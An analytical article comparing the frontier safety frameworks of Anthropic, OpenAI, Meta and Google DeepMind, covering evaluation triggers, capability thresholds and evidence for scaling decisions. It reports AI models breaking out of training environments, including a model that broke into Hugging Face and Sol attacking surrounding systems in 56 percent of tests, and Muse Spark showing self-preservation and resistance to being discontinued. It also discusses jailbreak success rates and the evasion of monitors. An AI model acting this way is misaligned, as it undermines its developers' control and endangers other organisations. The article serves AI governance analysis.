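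The fourfold condition is already close to a capability trigger, because it requires a gain in performance and measures that gain in compute. Comparing each model with the starting point, rather than with the model before it, also prevents a series of small improvements from avoiding a full assessment. If three successive models each have 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before, the second has about 3.2 times that of the starting point and the third about 5.8 times, so the third triggers a full assessment even though no single step does.

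Version 2.2 contained a stricter compute rule for cases where Anthropic had a model that needed the next level of security but could not yet provide it. Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater ability, defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute", and would pause a pretraining run that reached this level until the security was ready.

In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the fourfold and six-month conditions with a schedule for publishing Risk Reports. Anthropic committed to one every three to six months, with additional analysis between reports for certain new models. It has revised the details since. Under version 3.4, the current terms in Anthropic's policy are as follows:

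- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a stated date no more than 30 days before publication.
- A report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers internal models if Anthropic has determined that they could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier Risk Report.
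- When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of the new model.
- When Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly beyond those it has analysed in public, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

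Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it compares the model with any it has analysed in public, including in a *system card*, the document that accompanies a model's release. This change probably makes little difference, though the new rule sounds weaker. A model becomes a point of comparison for later ones only once Anthropic has published an analysis of it, so small improvements in unanalysed models still add up.

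The change for internal models matters more. Version 3.0 covered internal models that could pose significant additional risks related to any of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The current terms mention only misalignment and automated research. An internal model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology would not require an analysis until Anthropic released it. The narrower scope makes some sense because most people who might misuse such a model could not access it before release, but someone who stole the weights could still misuse it.

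The schedule also allows a model to be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. If Anthropic releases a model one day after the date that a Risk Report describes, it may publish that report a month later without covering the model, and then take another six months to publish the next. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis sooner if the model were significantly more capable than its predecessors, but Anthropic decides whether it is. The 30-day deadline for internal models likewise starts when Anthropic makes its determination, so taking longer to decide would also push back the deadline.

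These terms all concern publication, whereas the old conditions determined when Anthropic had to test. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, so Anthropic has to test those models at some point. But unlike the 2023 policy, version 3.4 sets no compute multiple or interval for tests during a training run. Compute now appears mainly in an example of what doubling the pace of AI progress would mean, in which effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold.

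This fits a change in the purpose of the tests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause. A company that has promised to pause at a threshold needs to measure often how close it is. Now that Anthropic mostly promises to explain its overall judgement of risk, a regular report may be enough, although it gives outsiders less warning.

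### What triggers an evaluation elsewhere

OpenAI's framework no longer contains a compute multiple. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. OpenAI gives several examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release to the public;
- any system able to act on its own that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees use it;
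- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights;
- a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below the "High" threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think it is significantly more capable. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

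These rules mostly take effect just before OpenAI deploys something. For models still in development, OpenAI commits to testing a suitable snapshot only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Testing during development therefore depends heavily on those forecasts, and OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it. This review reduces the dependence on forecasts because it is tied to a stage of development.

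Meta still uses compute as one of several triggers for a new assessment. It publishes an assessment when it releases a frontier model that it has pretrained from scratch. It also publishes one for a significant update that crosses a risk threshold or involves "a substantial increase in computing resources" over the total used for the last version it assessed. New tools, software for coordinating agents, or the ability to handle images or sound can also require an assessment if they materially increase dangerous abilities. This last condition fits Contemplating best. Smaller changes keep the existing risk level and need at least equivalent safeguards. Meta gives no figure for a "substantial" increase in compute, so applying that clause takes almost as much judgement as applying the others.

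In cybersecurity, Meta first gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta can stop there and rate the risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and must finish more realistic tests before deploying the model as planned. Ten attempts make this trigger quite sensitive. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model that succeeded on only 13 percent of single attempts would reach 75 percent. The rule therefore takes some account of what a user could achieve by spending more on computation.

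The other large developers also time their evaluations mainly by stage of development and gains in ability. By February 2025, Google DeepMind had dropped its sixfold aim. It planned instead to test its most powerful models regularly, and more often if the pace of progress made its safety buffer look too small. Its September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance.

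Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft screens models with general tests during and after pretraining, before deployment, and then at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model that shows frontier abilities gets a deeper assessment. Amazon's framework from the same month provides for evaluations during training, before deployment and before any major update that could meaningfully improve a model. xAI's August 2025 framework focuses on the results a model must achieve before release, such as lying in fewer than half the cases on MASK, the honesty test that Meta also used.

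### What is lost when judgement replaces a number

Almost all of these rules depend on words such as "significant", "material" and "plausible". The companies have good reasons for using them. No formula based on training compute would have picked out Contemplating, and a developer required to run a full evaluation after every fourfold increase might spend weeks testing a large but unremarkable model while neglecting a small and dangerous one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi, identifies flexibility as the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's new policy. But the company itself decides whether a change is significant.

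Quick automated tests largely solve another problem with capability triggers, which is that a developer cannot know whether a model is significantly more capable until it has tested it. OpenAI runs such tests on every model its framework covers, and scores above preset levels indicate that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. Because a developer can run the automated tests often, it does not need a compute multiple to decide when to test. But the tests must be sensitive enough. A model that hides its abilities, or that nobody has prompted well, will score too low to trigger the slower evaluation.

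Developers that abandon compute triggers also lose advance notice. A company that plans a run with ten times the compute of its last one can reserve staff for evaluations, install monitoring and improve its security before training begins. A capability trigger takes effect only once the model has the ability, which may be too late if the model can do harm inside the company. Forecasts that take expected compute into account, such as Meta's, can provide some of the same warning, but they do not oblige anyone to run a test on a particular date.

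A developer could let judgement and quick tests bring an evaluation forward, while also promising to run one after a stated increase in total training compute, including reinforcement learning. The compute limit would miss a system like Contemplating, which the capability triggers should catch, but it would prevent a company from continuing a very large run without an evaluation just because its staff had decided that nothing significant had changed. It would occasionally require an unnecessary evaluation. Meta's framework already has most of this structure and mainly lacks a specific compute threshold.

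## Which capabilities are thresholds, and how have the thresholds changed?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all set capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. All but Anthropic also set them for cyberattacks. The developers differ most in their approaches to loss of control. They also use the same labels for quite different levels of danger.

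### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI ranks capabilities as "High" if they amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if they open new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

At Meta, the labels depend more on when the harm could happen. A model is "high" if deploying it could contribute substantially to one of Meta's threat scenarios. It is "critical" if further development alone could do so, or if deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. If a model can help an expert design a new pathogen, but only people using the finished product could exploit this ability, OpenAI would rate it Critical and require safeguards during development. Meta could rate it high and require them only before deployment.

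Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but some of them are closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic describes each of its four current thresholds without ranking them.

### Biological and chemical weapons

| Developer and threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
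| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use laboratory equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon |
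| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Meta, high | Contribute substantially to any listed scenario once deployed, from small unskilled groups to experts developing new agents |

The lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly similar. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made the comparison more precise, setting what attackers could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It applied to attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. Version 3.4 no longer includes this comparison in the threshold for non-novel weapons.

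The higher thresholds differ more. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can be Critical if it enables a new threat, such as one comparable to the most dangerous class of agents on a US government list, which includes smallpox and anthrax, or if it can make a known, regulated agent by itself. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

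### Cyberattack

| Developer and threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
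| Meta, high | Contribute substantially to a damaging break-in at a typically protected organisation, the exploitation of serious unknown flaws, or large-scale fraud |
| Anthropic | No threshold |

Meta's high threshold can require much less than OpenAI's Critical threshold, which involves many systems. One of Meta's examples is a working demonstration that exploits a single critical flaw in popular software. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, calls OpenAI's High threshold vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. It also objects to the word "automating" in the High threshold's description of attacks, because a model could make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. OpenAI could answer that automation is only one way a model might remove a bottleneck.

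Anthropic's lack of a cyberattack threshold is surprising, given how well Claude Opus 4.6 did on hacking exercises. In 2025 the company listed cyber operations as a capability it would keep assessing. It said these skills might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary, and it planned to decide on a threshold in a later version of its framework. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns cyberattacks, so a model would not cross one through hacking ability alone.

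### Automated AI research

Developers worry about automated AI research because it could make every other ability improve faster than they can test for it or build safeguards.

| Developer and threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
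| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially accelerate AI progress, or automate any Google team working on AI at comparable cost |
| Meta, enhanced evaluation | Complete research tasks typical of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta, or substantially accelerate AI progress |

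OpenAI's High is a much earlier warning than Anthropic's threshold, since a company can give everyone an excellent assistant long before it can replace its research staff. The consequences at High are also lighter, mainly stronger security.

All four developers use the pace of progress as a threshold in some form. Meta considers progress substantially faster if models master at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' release. Only Anthropic has expressed its threshold as a specific increase in effective compute.

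### Two years of progress in one

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would consider the higher one, AI R&D-5, crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was on course to grow, as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

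Anthropic estimated the average from three factors. Physical training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements after pretraining were worth roughly threefold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

If effective compute grows by a factor of g in one year, it grows by g × g in two. Doubling the pace therefore squares the annual factor, and the threshold was

35² = 1,225

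Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000. The rounding matters little, because growing 1,000-fold at 35x a year takes 1.94 years rather than two. An error in the baseline matters much more, because squaring the baseline also squares the error. Anthropic called the threefold factor for later improvements an informal estimate. If the true factor were two, the baseline would be 23.5x and the threshold about 550x.

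Version 3.4 still refers to two years of progress in one year, but its example starts from a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Together, these give a 9x baseline and an 81x threshold.

| What the baseline includes | Growth in a normal year | Two years' growth in one |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2: compute, algorithms and later improvements | 35x | 1,225x |
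| Version 2.2 without later improvements | 11.8x | 138x |
| Version 3.4's example: compute and algorithms | 9x | 81x |

Most of the fifteenfold drop in Anthropic's threshold comes from leaving out improvements after pretraining. This also lowers the measured growth, so the threshold has not become fifteen times easier to reach. The 81x figure is only an illustration. The current test concerns the overall capabilities of AI systems, and Anthropic does not tie it to a particular index.

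The present test is stricter in other ways. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If progress had averaged 9x a year but reached 16x a year over three generations, the required rate would be 256x a year (two years of progress at 16x) instead of 81x. It must also be plausible that automation, and not more staff or chips alone, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

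In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its growth test would not be met if AI tools made research twice as fast but new ideas became twice as hard to find. Progress would continue at its old pace, and the same balance might persist. That decision is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway growth. But the company would depend on AI for much of its research, and checking that work could be difficult even at the old pace. Anthropic's alternative test, whether models could replace all its researchers, covers only the extreme version of this problem.

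OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's threshold. Its example is a generation of improvement in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace, a fivefold speedup. With Anthropic's annual baseline of 9x, a year at five times the normal pace would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000x, compared with 81x at double the pace. OpenAI requires only several months at this speed, but a tripling of the pace could still cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI calls its test a lagging indicator, since its models would already have been improving extremely fast for months. The alternative test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to provide an earlier warning.

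### Loss of control

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend, depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. Such a system must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, for example by manipulating how a company trains its next model. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without any new training.

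Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, focusing on losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in use. Its early tests include software tasks that take a professional at least two hours, and tests of whether a model can carry out a second, competing task without spoiling its main one. If a model passes one of these tests, Meta examines whether it can recognise and evade real monitoring.

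Google DeepMind's September 2025 levels concern whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no High or Critical level for loss of control as such. OpenAI instead studies long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards as "Research Categories". These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for a full threshold.

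### How developers redefined their thresholds

In 2023 Anthropic introduced numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which described both models and their safeguards, so an ASL-3 model required ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 it separated the two, using named capability thresholds for what models can do and ASL numbers only for safeguards. A threshold could then require stronger security without also requiring stricter limits on users.

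Under the same revision, a model's ability to replicate and survive independently no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards automatically, but led to further evaluation. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while still learning about the threats, and now thought that such abilities did not need ASL-3 protection at the levels it had first considered. The revision also added a threshold for AI research.

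In March 2025 Anthropic divided that threshold in two and added one for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each safety level before developing models at the level below. In version 2.2 Anthropic still promised details of the ASL-4 safeguards in a future update. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it stopped using numbered levels for future safeguards because fixed lists of controls had proved "overly rigid". The ASL labels now describe only protections already in place. Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds, along with the lower threshold for AI research.

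In April 2025, OpenAI reorganised its categories and removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no operational role. It divided model autonomy into three parts and kept only AI self-improvement as a full category, leaving long-range autonomy and self-replication for further research. It also made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, because outsiders cannot fully study the danger without classified information and because fissile material is hard to obtain.

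OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that many of its risks need a society-wide response and do not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The new criteria also require harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, which tends to exclude damage that builds up gradually. thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. The old Critical threshold described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their interests, an alarming ability to stop tracking. Persuasion and nuclear weapons reappear in the risk tiers of OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework.

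Meta's April 2026 revision made some thresholds broader. One threshold in the original framework (Meta, 2025) was an automated attack on a company with the best available security. The revised threshold requires only a substantial contribution to an attack on an organisation with typical security, although the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

In its change log, Meta somewhat overstates how much its risk thresholds changed. It writes that "substantially contribute to" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. But the old high threshold already covered models that provided "significant uplift" towards a scenario, and the new critical threshold still uses "uniquely enable" for dangers that arise only on deployment. The clearest expansion is that a model can now be critical because of what it might contribute to during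 development.

### When the threshold stays the same and a model reaches it

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is the best example of a model reaching a threshold whose definition had not changed. OpenAI wrote the current wording in April 2025, when it had no Critical models, and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, less than seventeen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold, which a critic had thought extremely high. More compute probably explains only part of this progress.

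OpenAI had not yet published its planned update. The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for Critical models and only required the company to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore had to decide what protection was sufficient while a valuable model was already waiting, a situation that writing rules in advance should prevent.

### When the safeguards change

A developer can also change the protection a threshold requires without changing the threshold itself. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working under the influence of a foreign state. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

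Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a general method of bypassing its filters was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This is a fair argument about likelihood, but one thief could publish the weights and give everyone a copy without safeguards.

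Meta changed its instructions for a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old rules already allowed Meta to reduce the risk and then reconsider, so the change is smaller than the labels suggest. But the old framework limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts, and access to a high-risk model to a core research team. The new one requires "heightened access controls" without specifying who may have access.

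OpenAI made its safeguards stricter after the Hugging Face breach. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. These changes do not alter what counts as Critical.

### Do developers loosen thresholds as models approach them?

A threshold has little effect on a developer while its models are far below it. Once a model comes close, the safeguards may delay a product or require expensive security, so the company has a strong reason to find fault with the old definition. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its current rewrite as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the existing text. The developers reply that their early definitions were guesses, and that experience with stronger models shows where those guesses were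 wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic conceded that its threshold for automated research had "proven difficult to operationalize", after revising it twice in four months.

The most suspicious redefinition is Anthropic's removal of AI R&D-4. In the same month, the company acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automated research. AI R&D-4 required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0's new sabotage threshold requires a similar argument, and may apply earlier because it requires only moderate autonomy. So Anthropic kept much of the protection but lost a fairly concrete test. Outsiders can roughly judge whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a company relies on a model "highly".

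Anthropic's May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold makes it easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Version 3.0 covered weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19, and the current version includes weapons of comparable severity. But the old wording covered models that "significantly help" a capable team, while the new wording requires the model to substitute for scarce expertise. A model that greatly speeds up such a team without replacing its missing specialist could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

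The timing of Meta's revision also looks bad. Meta dated the new framework 7 April 2026 and announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with its safety report on Muse Spark. Meta could not rule out that the model posed high chemical and biological risk before safeguards. The old label for that risk level would have been "Do not release", but Meta could probably have released Muse Spark under the old rules too, once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta calls the new version "more rigorous", which is fair for its coverage of cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for its limits on access to the weights.

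If early definitions were simply poor guesses, about as many should have been too lax as too strict, and the redefinitions fit this reasonably well. Anthropic added thresholds for AI research and state weapons programmes, and Meta broadened its cyber scenarios, while OpenAI dropped persuasion and Anthropic relaxed its rule on self-replication. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and in April 2026 it added a further set of Tracked Capability Levels.

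The charge seems stronger against the changes to safeguards than against the definitions of danger. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard and turned some requirements into recommendations for the industry, and Meta had removed its specific limits on access. OpenAI adopted stricter safeguards only after one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

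Developers could make future threshold revisions much easier to judge by publishing how their most capable model rates under both the old and the new wording. If the ratings differed, outsiders would know that the change had let the company avoid a safeguard, and could ask what evidence justified it.

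## What evidence must a developer have before it scales further?

To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer needs evidence of what the model can do. The developer also needs evidence that its safeguards would stop a determined person from misusing the model, and that it can carry out the next training run safely.

A developer can have good evidence about capability and safeguards and still know little about the next training run, because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. During reinforcement learning, the danger is that the model, which often works with tools, does something its developer never authorised. Filters that block customers' requests don't help with this, since no customers are involved.

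### Before release, or before training?

Developers must produce most of the evidence before release. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and Meta must show by then that its safeguards are adequate for a model it rates "high". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading human oversight.

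OpenAI has nevertheless had a rule about development since 2023. Under its first framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. Under the current version, a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Meta's rule for critical models is similar. But both rules apply only at the highest level of danger, so a company could conduct most of its training runs without producing any evidence that the runs themselves were safe.

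OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes closing this gap by requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement is much broader because it applies even if no test has found anything alarming.

Anthropic instead uses Risk Reports, which set out the main threats, the evaluation results, the safeguards in force and its judgement of how much risk remains across its models. This format suits dangers that build up across a company, such as staff relying on several models to write and check the same code. But Anthropic's policy does not require it to delay a training run until a report is finished.

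### From a test score to a decision

Developers usually start with automated tests. A high score is useful evidence straight away, but a low score means little until the testers have tried elicitation, which may involve getting past the model's refusals, giving it tools, allowing several attempts and rewriting the instructions.

Experts then assess what automated tests cannot measure. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice would rescue a failed experiment, and a professional hacker can try the model on real software. OpenAI calls this stage a deep dive. Staff put the results into an internal report, which needs to describe how they tested the model as well as how it scored, so that reviewers can tell whether a low score reflects an incapable model or bad prompting.

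At OpenAI, the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company, and then to the company's leadership, which decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, which is a weaker check than requiring its consent.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes Anthropic escalating high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. It also reports that bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when one of that company's models reaches an alert threshold. Both descriptions predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

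### The evidence on Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is an example of this evidence for one model. Its more than 150 pages cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with more ordinary problems such as flattery and factual errors. Some of the results on dangerous abilities are below, where higher scores mean greater ability.

| Domain | What the test measures | Muse Spark | Highest score among the models compared |
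|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Overcoming obstacles to a chemical threat | 66.7 | 53.3 (an open model) |
| Chemical and biological | Overcoming obstacles to a biological threat | 50.0 | 56.3 (an open model) |
| Chemical and biological | Carrying out the practical steps | 92.0 | 92.0 (an open model) |
| Chemical and biological | Using biological design software | 46.2 | 59.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
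| Cyberattack | CyberGym, on flaws in real software | 43.5 | 66.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Cyberattack | CyScenarioBench, on longer attack scenarios | 0.0 | 11.0 (GPT-5.4, on an earlier version) |
| Loss of control | MLE-bench, on machine-learning competitions | 15.8 | 52.0 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Loss of control | SHADE-Arena, on pursuing a hidden second task | 8.8 | 9.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Loss of control | Google DeepMind's stealth tests | 39.8 | 61.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

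For chemical and biological weapons, Meta tested both ordinary laboratory skills and specific obstacles that someone making a weapon would have to overcome. On the obstacles, it compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models, and Muse Spark clearly beat them only on chemical threats. Meta still concluded that it could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to its threat scenarios, and rated it "high" before safeguards. If Meta had asked only whether the model added to what people could already get elsewhere, it might have dismissed much of the danger.

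Meta then needed evidence that its safeguards worked. The deployed system refused 99.4 percent of requests about chemical agents, compared with 88.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 97.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta also installed systems to detect people who kept trying to misuse the model. On this basis it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released Muse Spark in Meta AI.

The safeguards performed less well against a persistent attacker. In a test covering forbidden content in general, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that content has nothing to do with weapons, so the result does not refute Meta's conclusion, but it suggests that refusal rates on plain requests are a poor guide to what an attacker could get.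 An outside team also found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate or lower" for a different reason, Muse Spark's limited hacking ability, which does not depend on the safeguards. The model showed about as much knowledge of hacking as its competitors but was much worse at doing it, and it completed none of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios.

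The argument about loss of control also relies heavily on Muse Spark's limited abilities. The model did poorly at machine-learning research, although the gap in the table probably exaggerates its weakness, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to remember entries that had won the competitions. It also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without getting worse at its main task. Its behaviour was less reassuring. It scored 47.7 on a test of misconduct by AI agents, where lower is better, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta saw some self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued in controlled settings, but judged that the model lacked the combination of abilities and inclinations needed for a serious loss of control.

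That verdict is reasonable for a weak agent. But if Meta trains a more skilful successor with the same inclinations, the company would need a different argument, and the Muse Spark results would be a reason to worry about the training run.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

In August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. By 1 September, it had said that the model met the threshold.

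The evidence for the September decision began with ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. Because the flaws were public, the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws in the V8 browser engine that became known more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

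A few successes of this kind are enough to show that a capability is present, however badly the model does on other tests. To rule a capability out, a developer has to show that the model fails wherever it matters, and that it fails because it lacks the ability. Suppose a model fails all of n independent attempts at some kind of task. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is

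p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Muse Spark failed all ten CyScenarioBench scenarios. If these were a random sample of similar attacks and Meta tried each one once, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Meta would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1 percent. This calculation accounts only for chance, so more failures would not rule out the possibility that the model had poor instructions or was holding back.

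Ruling out a capability gets more expensive as models approach the threshold, and the result is never quite certain. A developer can avoid this expense by admitting that it cannot rule the capability out, but it then has to pay for safeguards that the model may not need. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), meeting the stricter security standards required a lot of engineering work at OpenAI and caused significant costs and delays to research.

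Demonstrating the capability takes skilled people and time, so the proof comes after the model already has it. Astra could presumably do in early August much of what OpenAI confirmed in September. A developer that waited for proof would have used the model for those weeks without the stricter protections. OpenAI began applying the safeguards before the designation was firm, which seems right for a danger of this size.

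The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published evidence is slightly narrower. OpenAI's examples concern browser software and an operating system. OpenAI may well have more evidence than it published, and wrongly choosing the stricter label is safer than wrongly choosing the looser one. But other developers can't tell from these examples how many systems count as "many".

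OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made five would have about a 36 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and monitors accounts.

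OpenAI tested Astra's own conduct with tasks modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which the model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very difficult problem. Sol, without its production safeguards, took the opportunity in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew which failure to look for, and had focused training on that kind of behaviour. The result is weaker evidence about failures that OpenAI has not yet seen.

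### Safety cases for training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers use safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power stations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In a safety case, the developer states a conclusion, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one, so a critic can see which claim is weakest. A list of test results, by contrast, leaves readers to work out what the results imply.

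OpenAI's September guidelines deal with alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, and not the later use of the model. The main claims in a case for such a run would be roughly these:

- *The training will not teach the model to misbehave.* As evidence, the developer could show that staff and AI agents have checked the training tasks for faults, and that the scoring penalises models for cheating.
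- *A model that misbehaves anyway cannot reach anything important.* The developer would need to have attacked its own containment, using snapshots from frontier runs, and repaired the gaps.
- *If containment fails, somebody will notice in time.* The monitoring must catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run must pause automatically.

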